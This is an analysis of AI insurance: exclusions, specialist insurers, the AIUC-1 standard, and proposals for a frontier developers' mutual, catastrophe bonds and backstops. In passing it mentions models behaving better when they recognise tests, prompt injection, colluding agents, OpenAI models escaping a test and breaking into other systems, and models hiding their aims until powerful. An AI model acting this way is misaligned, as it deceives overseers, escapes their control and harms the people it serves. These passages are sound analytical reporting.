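The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. By comparison, the American nuclear pool provides $500 million for a single power station. Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Cover like OpenAI's would have paid at most a fifth of that, and only if it included copyright claims. Kalinich, whose company arranged OpenAI's cover, has said that insurers don't yet have enough capacity for companies that provide frontier models.

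Limits like this leave an insurer with little reason to pay for research into preventing catastrophes. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident, and a research project would halve that chance. The project would prevent an average of $50 million in losses a year. An insurer with a $300 million limit would save only $1.5 million of that, and the developer, its customers and the public would save the other $48.5 million.

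OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up captive insurers, which would keep more of the risk with the developers. But the developers also pass some of the risk on to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months. Big developers promise to cover their customers against some intellectual property claims, but not most other losses. If a business pays $60,000 a year for a model and an agent built on it causes a $2 million loss, the business could recover at most $60,000 from the developer. If its insurer has also excluded AI, the business bears the remaining $1.94 million.

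Safer models would therefore be worth a good deal to these businesses as a group, but no single business would gain enough to justify paying for alignment research. Companies that use AI have no obvious equivalent of the anesthesiologists' professional society to pay for it on everyone's behalf.

### An exclusion costs less than research

Suppose silent AI cover costs an insurer $20 million a year. An exclusion would save that amount, minus some legal and filing costs, once the policies renew. ISO has already written the text. A research project that cut AI losses by 2% would save the insurer $400,000 a year, but it might take years to work, and competitors would get the benefit for free.

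Silent cover brings in no extra premium, so an insurer that excludes AI losses risks only losing customers. With these invented figures, the exclusion would be worthwhile unless the insurer lost customers who brought in more than a fifth of its profit. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Jergler, expects some insurers to hesitate because broad exclusions make their policies less attractive. But the customers who leave would tend to be the ones that use AI most. An insurer that kept its silent cover would attract them, see its AI losses grow, and soon want an exclusion too. This may explain why AIG would file for an exclusion that it doesn't plan to use, since it can then follow quickly if its competitors exclude AI first.

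Partial exclusions may be a bigger obstacle to alignment research than blanket ones, because they are more likely to last. Even Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to cover AI agents, suggest excluding losses that are currently uninsurable, such as those from a failure at the model provider. An insurer that followed this advice would still cover losses caused by a customer giving its agent too much access to files. It would have a reason to fund research on permissions and monitoring, but much less reason to fund research on making the underlying models safer.

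Trout and colleagues add that insurers can't enforce such an exclusion without good logs, since they would have to show whether the model or the customer's system had failed. Insurers may therefore pay for better ways of investigating AI accidents, if only to decide which claims to refuse. Developers could use the same methods to find out why an agent misbehaved.

### Could exclusions lead to better cover?

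Many people in the industry expect insurers to exclude AI losses from general policies and then sell separate AI policies. Insurers did this with cyber losses, and the separate cyber policies eventually required customers to have particular safeguards. Lyons sees the same pattern with AI, but faster. A separate policy lets the insurer charge for AI risk, learn from claims, and set conditions. An insurer with silent cover, where the policy neither includes nor excludes AI explicitly, can't estimate how much safety research would save it.

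The AI insurance market could become large enough for insurers to fund research. The Geneva Association cites a Deloitte forecast that it could reach $4.7 billion worldwide by 2032. If claims took 53% of that, as they did in American cyber insurance in 2025, insurers would pay out about $2.5 billion a year. A $5 million research project would then pay for itself if it cut claims by 0.2% for one year. But cyber insurers already face claims large enough for small reductions to cover the cost of research, and they have spent their money mostly on pricing and their own customers' defences. The cyber precedent is therefore decent evidence that conditional cover will follow the exclusions, but much weaker evidence that insurers will then pay for alignment research.

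Cyber insurance also had more time, taking about 20 years to become a standard product. When ISO excluded cyber losses from general policies, businesses could already buy separate cover. For AI, Rosanes reports that insurers offer no replacement cover in the admitted market, where state regulators oversee policies, although a few specialists sell AI cover. Trout and colleagues say the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, growing about eightfold in a year. An insurer that excluded AI and waited for claims data would learn about agents that few people still used. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers should test current systems instead.

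Cyber insurers became strict about safeguards only after ransomware cost them a lot of money. If insurers exclude AI before the first wave of serious losses, businesses and their victims will bear those losses. The insurers would then have few claims files to study and no large losses of their own to make them act.

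## What insurers that sell AI cover have paid for

Most insurers are deciding whether to exclude AI, but a few companies sell policies that cover it by name. One is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose co-founder Rajiv Dattani expects insurers to pay for safety research too. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote with Trout and Kvist, lists "funding safety research" among the ways insurers manage a new risk and profit from it. The paper gives old examples from electrical testing and car crashes. For AI, it describes the standards, audits and risk models that AIUC is developing, which are loss control and pricing research.

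By December 2026, companies that sell AI cover had paid for testing, some work on pricing and a little research on auditing. No insurer appears among the named funders of the main alignment research programmes.

### Who sells AI cover and who pays the claims

Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold aiSure, which mainly insures the performance of AI models. A company that sells a fraud-detection model, for example, can promise its customers a certain accuracy, and Munich Re pays if the model falls short. Trout and colleagues expect guarantees like this to become a smaller part of the market as insurers cover more of the harm that AI agents do.

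Some insurers cover that harm by adding AI to an existing policy, often with a low limit. AgentInsured, a website for European buyers of AI cover, reports that Beazley's and QBE's cyber policies cap AI payouts at about 10% of the total limit.

Others sell separate AI policies. AIUC insured ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, against data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes up (TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026)). AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover (Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*). That is also the highest limit Trout and colleagues give for any separate AI policy. They think the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much.

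| Seller | Typical customer | Who pays the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Large companies | Munich Re |
| Armilla | Large companies | Syndicates at Lloyd's of London |
| Testudo | Companies with $10 million to $500 million in revenue | A syndicate at Lloyd's run by Apollo |
| AIUC | Companies that sell AI agents | Other insurers |

Of these four, only Munich Re carries the risk itself. Armilla is a Lloyd's coverholder, which means it accepts customers on behalf of one or more syndicates, the groups of investors that back policies at Lloyd's (AgentInsured, *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model*). The syndicates pay the claims.

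This arrangement weakens the seller's reason to pay for research. Suppose, using invented figures, that a start-up sells AI cover for $20 million in premiums and keeps a 25% commission, or $5 million. A research project then prevents $1 million of claims. The insurers behind the policies save the $1 million, and the start-up gets only its contractual share of the profit, which at 20% is $200,000. The start-up still needs to keep claims low, because the insurers could stop backing it, but it can do that more cheaply by choosing careful customers and testing their AI agents.

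### From a test to a premium

Trout and colleagues describe a way to price cover for an AI agent without waiting for years of claims data. In their hypothetical example, a retailer wants to insure an agent that answers customers' questions and grants refunds.

The insurer first asks what the agent can do. An agent that pays refunds itself is riskier than one that recommends them to an employee. The insurer also asks who is responsible for the agent and how much they know. It might check whether they have heard of the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three abilities: handling untrusted input, reading private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. An agent with all three could read a malicious email, look up customers' card numbers and send them to the attacker.

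Testers then run the agent through thousands of realistic conversations to see how often it makes mistakes. They also attack it to find out how bad its mistakes can get. If the retailer uses several agents that work together, the testers can corrupt one agent's output and check whether the others detect it.

The insurer now has enough information to estimate a price. Trout and colleagues multiply the cost of a failure by its probability and by how much the customer uses the agent, then adjust for the system's design, the industry and the risk of correlated losses.

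| Step (invented figures) | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds in tests | 10 in 10,000 conversations | 0.1% |
| Conversations per year | 2 million | 2,000 wrong refunds |
| Average cost of a wrong refund | $60 | $120,000 |
| The agent pays refunds without approval | × 1.3 | $156,000 |
| A cap on the size of each refund | × 0.8 | $124,800 |
| Retail is safer than finance | × 0.9 | $112,320 |
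| Allowance for correlated losses | × 1.25 | $140,400 |
| Profit margin of 10% | ÷ 0.9 | $156,000 |

Their formula has no term for the insurer's expenses. If those took another 30% of the premium, the retailer would pay $234,000.

The test result is also imprecise. With ten failures in 10,000 conversations, the true failure rate could easily be half or almost twice the measured rate, so the $156,000 premium might need to be anywhere from about $75,000 to $290,000. Running more tests would cost little and narrow the range.

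Tests help much less with rare disasters. If a failure never happens in 10,000 tests, its true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, which would mean 600 failures a year at this retailer. An insurer can absorb those losses if each failure costs $60. If each costs $1 million, the tests are almost useless for setting a price, and the insurer will rely on a low policy limit instead. Testers can trigger some of these failures by attacking the agent, but they may miss others.

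The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves with real customers as it did in the tests. If the underlying model recognised the tests and behaved better during them, the premium would be too low for every policyholder that used the model. Alignment researchers already study this problem for other reasons. Their work would also help an insurer that prices by testing to set its premiums, so it is one of the few kinds of alignment research with an obvious use in insurance.

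Insurers can also use prices to encourage customers to adopt safer designs. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Many defences try to recognise the malicious text, but a clever attacker can get past them. CaMeL, a method from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, keeps the user's instructions separate from untrusted data so that the data can't redirect the agent. Trout and colleagues want insurers to give a bigger discount for this stronger defence. Insurers would then help spread a method that others had paid to invent, as malpractice insurers did with pulse oximeters.

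### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC has also written AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. It has more than 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. AIUC modeled it on SOC 2, a type of audit report that software companies show to business customers. An outside auditor checks a company's policies and safeguards once a year, and its agent has to pass technical tests every quarter. According to the inspection company LRQA, these tests include thousands of simulated attacks.

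According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the tests check whether an attacker can hijack the agent or talk it into breaking its rules, whether the agent makes things up, and whether it uses tools without permission. ElevenLabs, which holds the certificate, says companies also need safeguards against harmful output such as deception and risky advice.

AIUC-1 is more specific than most alternatives. To deal with hallucinations, it calls for filters that check answers against source material, citations that users can follow, and an outside test that the agent has to pass. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention hallucinations. But ISO 42001 needs revising much less often than AIUC-1, which AIUC updates every quarter.

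LRQA lists the law firm Orrick, the research organisation MITRE, Stanford, MIT and the Cloud Security Alliance as partners in developing AIUC-1. More than 100 people who manage risk at large companies gave feedback, and the standard reflects their needs by covering the safe use of agents inside businesses. A certified company has to put good safeguards around a model. The standard has no requirements for the companies that provide the underlying models, so it doesn't require them to train safer ones.

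### Could certification become box-ticking?

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser describes several ways the standard could go wrong. It doesn't define an AI agent, so a company decides which of its systems to certify. Zeltser adds that the company also chooses its own auditor, who may be less thorough in order to win repeat business, and that it can meet some of the safety and society requirements with paperwork alone.

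Zeltser's biggest concern is that AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That is only partly convincing, because other insurers back the policies. AIUC would suffer mainly if those insurers lost confidence in it, which might take years. Underwriters Laboratories, which had a similar conflict of interest, let outside experts approve its findings.

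The quarterly tests are the best protection against box-ticking. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with Dattani and an auditor, argues that an agent either withstands thousands of attacks or it doesn't. This is fair for security, where a tester can see whether an attack worked. It doesn't show that certified agents cause fewer insurance claims, and the AIUC-1 standard is too new for anyone to have shown that.

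Trout and colleagues rely on cyber insurance for evidence that this kind of loss control works. They divide the 20 largest American cyber insurers into four equal groups by the share of premiums that each paid out in claims. The gap between the best and worst groups was 53 percentage points in 2019 and 74 in 2020, when ransomware surged. They conclude that the best insurers chose customers more carefully and protected them better. But they sorted the insurers by their results, so luck alone would produce a gap, and a bad year for claims would widen it. Their evidence would be more convincing if the same insurers stayed in the best group year after year.

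They also cite a German survey in which cyber losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. This is better evidence, although businesses that buy cyber insurance may have been more careful from the start.

### Research that insurers have paid for

AIUC's one known donation to AI safety research went to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. AVERI studies how outsiders could audit frontier developers but doesn't do audits itself. It had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Brundage said AIUC donated because it saw that auditing was valuable for checking compliance with its standards. AIUC didn't disclose the amount, but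 the gift was probably modest, since AIUC itself had raised only $15 million in the funding round that Fortune (2025) reported.

This donation is the closest a specialist AI insurer has come to paying for frontier AI safety. Better audits of developers would help everyone who uses their models, no matter who insures them. But audits find problems, and someone still has to work out how to fix them. The gift may also reflect the founders' beliefs more than an insurer's incentives. Dattani is on the board of METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and his co-founder Rune Kvist is on the board of the Center for AI Safety.

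The French insurer AXA is a partner in a £2 million project called AI2, with the universities of Edinburgh, Warwick and Oxford. The University of Edinburgh says the project aims to enable insurers to price AI risks accurately in areas such as transport and healthcare. According to Reinsurance News, a public research council, industry and the universities share the cost, so AXA's share is below £2 million.

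AI2 goes a little beyond pricing. The University of Warwick plans to develop tools that provide guarantees about an AI system's security, privacy, fairness and resilience, and to study how such guarantees could affect premiums. If the tools work, other companies could use them too, which would make this part upstream research. AXA also has a joint laboratory with Sorbonne University in Paris that studies how to explain AI models' decisions. This research is useful to an insurer that uses such models itself, but it is only loosely related to working out whether a frontier model is pursuing the wrong goal.

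| Who paid | What for | Amount | Kind of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXA, a public research council and others | AI2 | £2 million in total | Mostly pricing, some upstream |
| AXA | Laboratory with Sorbonne University | Undisclosed | Partly upstream |
| AIUC | Donation to AVERI | Undisclosed | Loss control (auditing) |
| AIUC | Writing and updating AIUC-1 | Undisclosed | Loss control |
| Insurers, through the Geneva Association | Study of generative AI, with a survey of 600 businesses | Undisclosed | Pricing |
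| Liberty Mutual | AI research at MIT | $25 million over five years | General AI research |
| Aioi Nissay Dowa | AI laboratory in Oxford | Undisclosed | Mostly uses of AI |

The last two rows list research funding, but not safety funding. Liberty Mutual funded AI research in general, from computer vision to data privacy. The Japanese insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa set up its Oxford laboratory with Mind Foundry, an AI company in which it had invested. BusinessCloud lists the laboratory's topics as mobility, autonomous driving, the future of insurance, climate and health.

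The table leaves out the tests that insurers run on their customers' systems, which they rarely publish. Munich Re has probably spent a good deal on these since 2018. But it isn't known for funding alignment research, and neither are Armilla, Testudo or CFC, a London cyber specialist that also insures AI companies.

### Who funds alignment research instead

The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, is one of the largest public funds for alignment and safety research. It started in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), and has since grown to more than £27 million. The institute names government bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia among the backers, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, and several charities and investment funds, but it doesn't name an insurer.

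FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research, secured more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists its principal supporters, including the grant-makers Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, but names no insurer. Companies usually like to publicise such gifts, though an insurer could have given money privately or through another fund.

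A comparison with Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI, helps explain insurers' absence. Insurance Journal's *Nvidia Pledges $250 Million to UK AI Safety Research* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Nvidia pledged $250 million worth of computing to Britain over five years for AI security research. Nvidia sells more chips if people trust AI enough to use it widely, no matter who insures them. An insurer with a few small AI policies has much less at stake. If it had $100 million of AI claims a year, a figure invented for illustration, it would need to prevent half of them to justify spending $50 million a year, the annual value of Nvidia's pledge.

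### The proposal for a joint research body

In July 2026 Trout and colleagues proposed that insurers and reinsurers set up a shared research body for AI agents, modelled on the car insurers' institute. It would mainly study what happens when many agents interact. They estimate that no more than 50 people in the world study this full-time. An agent that passes every test might still help cause a disaster, for example if thousands of trading agents reacted to one another's sales and drove prices down.

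The work they want insurers to support includes several kinds of research:

- **Mapping shared dependence.** Researchers would track how many agents rely on the same model, cloud provider or data source. Insurers could use this to avoid taking on too much of one risk, so it is pricing research.
- **Testing groups of agents.** Most testers attack one agent at a time. The new tests would look for agents that spread malicious instructions or work together against their users.
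- **Containing failures.** Engineers would design circuit breakers that pause agents when they start to behave strangely, much as a stock exchange halts trading. They would also design firewalls between companies' agents and a way for agents to prove who they work for. This is upstream research, since it would protect uninsured companies too.
- **Studying agents' tendencies.** Researchers would measure how prone different models are to flattery, cooperation or betrayal, and whether this predicts losses.

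The last item is the closest to alignment research, although its purpose is to predict models' behavior rather than change it. Trout and colleagues note that developers already invest heavily in alignment, and they want insurers to work on problems that no single developer is responsible for. They also discuss using interpretability to investigate accidents, but think this is unlikely to be practical soon because the tools are immature and developers would have to give investigators deep access to their models.

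Under the proposal, insurers and reinsurers would pay, but it gives no budget and no rule for dividing the cost. The cost needn't be large. Another 50 researchers at $300,000 each (an invented figure) would cost $15 million a year. That is less than the property insurers' storm institute spent in 2023, and about 0.3% of the AI insurance market that Deloitte forecasts for 2032.

Sharing the bill fairly would be harder. If insurers paid in proportion to their AI premiums, as car insurers do with their car premiums, an insurer with a lot of silent AI cover might owe almost nothing. Insurers that exclude AI would have little reason to join. A levy based on all business insurance premiums would avoid the problem with silent cover but would annoy the insurers that exclude AI even more.

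The proposal's 37 authors include people who would benefit from it. Four work at AIUC, though the conflict-of-interest note gives the number as three. Another four are from AVERI, which AIUC helps to fund. One author works at Moody's, and the paper recommends that firms such as Moody's model AI catastrophes. AIUC would gain most directly from the advice that insurers should reward certification. The authors disclose that conflict and give AIUC-1's disadvantages alongside its strengths. The proposed research body is less self-serving, but a small specialist would still benefit because it would pay low dues and could use all the results.

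Four of the paper's authors work for QBE and one works for Generali, so at least some people at large insurers take the idea seriously. The paper makes clear that their authorship doesn't commit their employers. By early December 2026, no insurer appeared to have publicly promised money for the body.

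## A proposed mutual or compulsory pool for frontier AI developers

The largest standalone AI policies cover about $50 million, a small fraction of the losses from an accident that cost billions. In December 2025, Trout proposed a law requiring the few frontier developers to buy much larger policies that cover only catastrophes. A single insurer would cover all the developers, and Trout expects it to pay for safety research that no developer has enough reason to fund alone.

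### Why developers may underfund safety research

A developer that finds a better way to monitor its models can't easily keep the idea to itself, because employees change jobs and competitors can copy an algorithm far more easily than a data centre. Trout adds that research costs the same however many customers a developer has, so the money is harder to recoup when several developers share the market.

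Suppose a $30 million project would save each of five developers $10 million in accident costs (these figures are invented). A developer that paid for it alone would lose $20 million, although the five together would gain $20 million. An insurer that paid for all five developers' accidents would save $50 million, so it would fund the project.

This problem mostly affects research on rare disasters. Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, so a developer that reduces this wins business. Few customers pick a model because it is slightly less likely to help a terrorist make a pathogen. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems, and reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70% also wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence doesn't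 measure the shortfall or show that leaking ideas are the main cause. Developers do pay for a good deal of alignment research and publish some of it.

Lawsuits don't solve the problem either. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should be central to AI governance but concedes that it can't fund public goods. A developer that has to pay for the harm it causes will take more care with its own models, but it earns nothing when its research prevents a competitor's accident. Weil suggests funding such research through prizes, subsidies and philanthropy. Trout's single insurer could also fund it, because that insurer would have to pay for the competitor's accident too.

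### Two kinds of mandate

Trout compares two laws that would make insurance compulsory and thinks the broad one would achieve very little.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use their models | The few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
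| Exclusions | Insurers can add many | None for biological or nuclear harm, failing infrastructure or widespread failures of AI agents |
| Pure captives | Allowed | Banned |
| Insurer's credit rating | No minimum | A or better |

Under the broad mandate, several insurers would probably compete for the business, make some effort to price the risk, and then mostly wait for claims. The largest developers would insure themselves through pure captives. Insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. Even if the law forbade these exclusions, a limit of $100 million is only about where insurers start to give a policy special attention, people in the industry told Trout.

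The narrow mandate would change much more, since almost nobody has this cover now, but developers might not be able to buy enough of it. After talking to insurers, Trout concluded that a few might cover a developer for a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for ordinary cyber cover. Insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million, and a law that required $2 billion of cover could then halt frontier development. Trout doesn't want that, so the plan depends on creating a new insurer.

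### A mutual or a forced pool

Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, and that it threaten to impose a pool if they don't. The pool would be a joint underwriting association, which insurers would have to join. Either one would almost certainly be a monopoly.

Trout prefers the mutual partly because it would return any surplus to its members, making it cheaper. Developers could also lend it engineers, as nuclear operators have done for their industry body, while a compulsory pool would have to hire experts or rely on what the developers chose to tell it.

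The members of a mutual would also gain more from safety than an insurer would. A serious AI accident could turn the public against every developer, as Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power, and no policy would pay for the lost business. The insurers in a pool would lose little beyond their claims and some premiums from a line of business they never wanted.

The history of mutuals only partly supports this argument. The factory mutuals did excellent research on fires, but Liberty Mutual closed its research institute. NEIL, the nuclear operators' mutual, pressed its members to be careful but left most research to a separate body. An AI mutual could likewise inspect its members well but leave research to others, unless its rules set aside money for it.

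Developers might also wait too long to form a pool. Nuclear operators had shared liability for one another's disasters since 1975, but they formed NEIL only after Three Mile Island. They would have paid their share only after an accident, as Trout notes, and a payment like that is easier to ignore than an annual premium.

Competitors that agree on safety rules also risk breaking antitrust law. Trout points out that the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much of that law unless they organise a boycott, so the mutual couldn't arbitrarily turn a developer away. This restriction would matter if cover were compulsory, since a developer without cover would have to stop work.

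### A possible research budget

Trout doesn't propose a research budget, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose five developers each buy $2 billion of cover at an annual premium of 8% of the limit. Each pays $160 million a year, and the mutual collects $800 million. If it spends 5% of that on research, the budget is $40 million a year.

The 8% is the least certain figure, because Trout's range of 6% to 10% applies to much smaller policies. The rate could be lower for a $2 billion limit, since a loss is less likely to reach the top of a big policy than of a small one. It could also be higher, because a new mutual has to build up capital. The 5% is also a guess, and a generous one, since the research share of Germany's accident insurers is probably below 2%. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

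| Price of cover (share of limit) | Yearly premiums | Research at 1.5% | Research at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $300 million | $4.5 million | $15 million |
| 6% | $600 million | $9 million | $30 million |
| 8% | $800 million | $12 million | $40 million |
| 10% | $1 billion | $15 million | $50 million |

A budget of $40 million would be about twice what the property insurers' storm institute spent in 2023, but less than 1% of the estimated $5 billion or more that OpenAI alone spent on research and development in 2024. The $40 million could fund a good number of independent researchers, but not many experiments that need as much computing power as training a frontier model.

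A mutual that considered only claims might not spend even that much. If each developer had a 1% chance a year of an accident that used up its whole limit, claims would average $100 million a year. The research would have to cut them by 40% to pay for itself in one year, or by 8% if the benefits lasted for five. To justify the spending, the developers would need to count the other losses a disaster would cause them.

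The mutual would also have to survive its first claim. With premiums of $800 million a year, it would need two and a half years to collect enough to pay for one accident at the full limit, and a flaw shared by all five developers could cost it $10 billion at once. It would need capital from its members, or the right to charge them more after an accident, as NEIL has. With its finances this fragile, research spending would be easy to cut.

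### How the policy limit caps the incentive

Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, and research cuts its annual probability from 1% to 0.9%. Society saves an average of $100 million a year (0.1% of $100 billion), but an insurer with a $2 billion limit saves only $2 million a year (0.1% of $2 billion).

| Who bears the loss | Most they would pay | Yearly value of the research |
|---|---|---|
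| Insurer with a $300 million limit | $300 million | $0.3 million |
| Mutual with a $2 billion limit | $2 billion | $2 million |
| Insurers with a combined $20 billion limit | $20 billion | $20 million |
| Society | $100 billion | $100 million |

Trout thinks commercial insurers could provide at most about $20 billion to any one company. Even at that limit, insurers would save only a fifth of what society would.

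The limit also affects which research the mutual would choose. A second project that cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 5% to 4% would save both society and the mutual $20 million a year. The mutual would value this project ten times as much as the one that prevents the $100 billion disaster, although preventing the disaster is worth five times as much to society. So under Trout's mandate, the insurer could focus on catastrophes and still have the most reason to prevent the smallest ones.

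The developer would have to pay the other $98 billion, if victims could prove their case and the developer had the money. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars when Trout examined their finances in 2025. A company that wealthy has reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster, whatever its insurance covers. A start-up can lose no more than it has, so victims or taxpayers would pay for the rest.

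In an earlier paper, Trout argued that developers should be liable for up to about $200 billion, because a much higher cap would probably lead them to reduce their activity rather than take more care. A $2 billion policy covers 1% of that.

### Loss of control and human extinction

Some accidents with misaligned AI would cause losses well within the limit. An agent might escape from a test and break into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. A mutual that had to pay for the damage would gain from research on monitoring agents, restricting their access and shutting them down quickly.

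A larger loss of control would cost the mutual no more than a moderate one. If an AI system did $10 trillion of damage before anyone stopped it, the mutual would still owe $2 billion for that developer, assuming courts and insurers were still working. If humanity went extinct, it would owe nothing, because no one would be left to make a claim. Under the funding condition, research that only reduced the risk of extinction would therefore have no financial value to an insurer. The people who run the mutual would presumably want to prevent extinction for their own sake, but so would the people who run the developers, and insurance does not strengthen that motive.

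Trout accepts that nobody can sell insurance against extinction, but argues that preventing ordinary catastrophes should also help prevent extinction, to the extent that the two are correlated. This is plausible for some causes. For example, better security would help stop criminals from stealing a model and help stop a model from copying itself to outside computers.

The reply is much weaker for a model that hides its aims until it is powerful enough to succeed. Such a model might cause no insured losses beforehand, so an insurer that studied only past claims would think it was safe. Weil finds the same gap in liability law. He has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that developers also pay for the disaster that nearly happened. This doesn't work if no smaller accident comes before the disaster.

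In another 2024 paper, Trout doubts that punitive damages would work well even when there is a warning. Courts would have to estimate how closely a small accident was related to an enormous one, and would probably do so inconsistently. Developers might decide that good lawyers were a better investment than safety.

### Late benefits and low standards

A compulsory mutual could afford to fund research that took years to pay off, because its members couldn't leave for a cheaper insurer. It would also have a reason in 2027 to look for flaws in models that might not cause a disaster until 2030, because it would still have to pay for the damage. But some members might prefer a lower premium now, such as a start-up that could run out of money in 2028.

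Negligence law could give the mutual a reason not to fund some research. Suppose no developer can reliably detect a certain kind of deception, and a model deceives its users and causes a disaster. If the court finds that the model's developer was not negligent because it took the same precautions as its competitors, the mutual pays nothing. But if the mutual had funded a detection method that four of the five developers adopted, the fifth might lose the same lawsuit for not using it, and the mutual would owe up to $2 billion.

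Trout's main answer is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. The mutual would then owe the money with or without the detection method, and research could only reduce its claims. Trout adds that even under negligence an insurer may welcome higher standards if they make its losses steadier. That is reasonable, but only strict liability removes the conflict. A mandate without strict liability could make the problem worse by giving a company that benefits from low standards control over all the industry's research decisions.

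### Who would control the mutual?

A mutual's policyholders elect its board, so the developers would be supervising themselves. Trout replies that no single developer would control the board. Each would also share the cost of the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to insist that they be careful.

That would restrain one reckless member better than it would counter an interest all the members share. All five developers might want low premiums, quick approval for new models and no research that could embarrass them. NEIL serves a few dozen operators, and they don't expect one reactor owner to take over the electricity market. Five AI companies in a race could easily use safety rules to slow each other down, or agree on rules that slow no one.

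Trout's requirement for an A rating would help, since a rating agency could object if the members underpriced their own risk. Outside reinsurers with a lot of money at stake would help too, but Trout and colleagues don't expect traditional insurers to supply most of the cover. The mutual would probably need some independent directors and a regulator that could see its inspection reports.

Developers could also try to avoid the mutual by insuring themselves through a pure captive, an insurer owned by the one company it covers. The mandate bans pure captives to prevent this, since they wouldn't pool research and aren't independent of their owners. The proposed mutual is a group captive, which several companies own together. Without a mandate, a rich developer has little need for either kind of captive, because it could pay $2 billion out of its own assets and would gain little from spending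 $160 million a year on cover.

A mandate in one country could also push development elsewhere. Weil warns that any strong liability regime has this weakness, because courts may struggle to collect damages from a foreign developer with few local assets. Foreign developers could still make their models safer by using research the mutual published, though they wouldn't have helped pay for it.

### Catastrophe bonds

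*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes raising the money from investors instead. A developer would set up a separate company to sell bonds and keep the proceeds in safe assets. The developer would pay investors a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe happened, some or all of the proceeds would pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that money.

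The proposal assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money each year and would want a large reward for the uncertainty. It therefore adds four to six times the expected loss, for a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to the proposal, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

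None of the coupon would go to research. By their own assumptions, investors would lose $7 million to $10 million in an average year and keep the remaining $40 million or so, which happens to be about the mutual's estimated research budget.

The bonds could still reward safety, because the coupon would depend on an independent index of each developer's safety practices. A developer with $100 million of bonds would save $4 million a year if its coupon fell from 14% to 10%. That saving might persuade the developer to accept an audit, but it wouldn't pay for much alignment research. An investor with a small share of the bonds would have even less reason to fund such research.

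The bonds also have to specify what counts as a catastrophe. Payment could depend on a court's decision, which would be accurate but might take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of resources, would allow quick payment, but someone would have to choose the right event in advance. Investors could also lose money on the bonds and their shares at once, because an AI disaster would probably sink AI shares the same day, whereas hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks.

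Trout and colleagues expect the bonds to play a small part. Similar bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and investors would first need someone to assess the developers. That assessment is pricing research, which the bond market could help pay for.

### Government backstops

Governments could cover losses too large for the mutual or investors. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop for correlated AI losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power, and introduce it in stages. The developers' insurer would pay first, all the developers would share the next layer, and the government would cover the rest.

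The shared layer would give developers the strongest incentive to fund research. If developers together had to pay the first $20 billion of any disaster, a project that cuts the annual risk of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.9% would be worth $20 million a year to them, compared with $2 million to the mutual alone. The government's layer gives developers no such incentive, and may weaken their existing one if they pay nothing for the coverage.

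Trout and colleagues argue that governments already bear this risk, since they would have to help after a disaster whatever they had promised. A formal backstop would at least let them ask for something in return, such as better security, more transparency or a yearly contribution. Governments could also give the insurer summary scores that no private tester could produce, from classified tests of, for example, how much a model helps with biological weapons. These scores would improve both pricing and the choice of research.

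### A direct levy on developers

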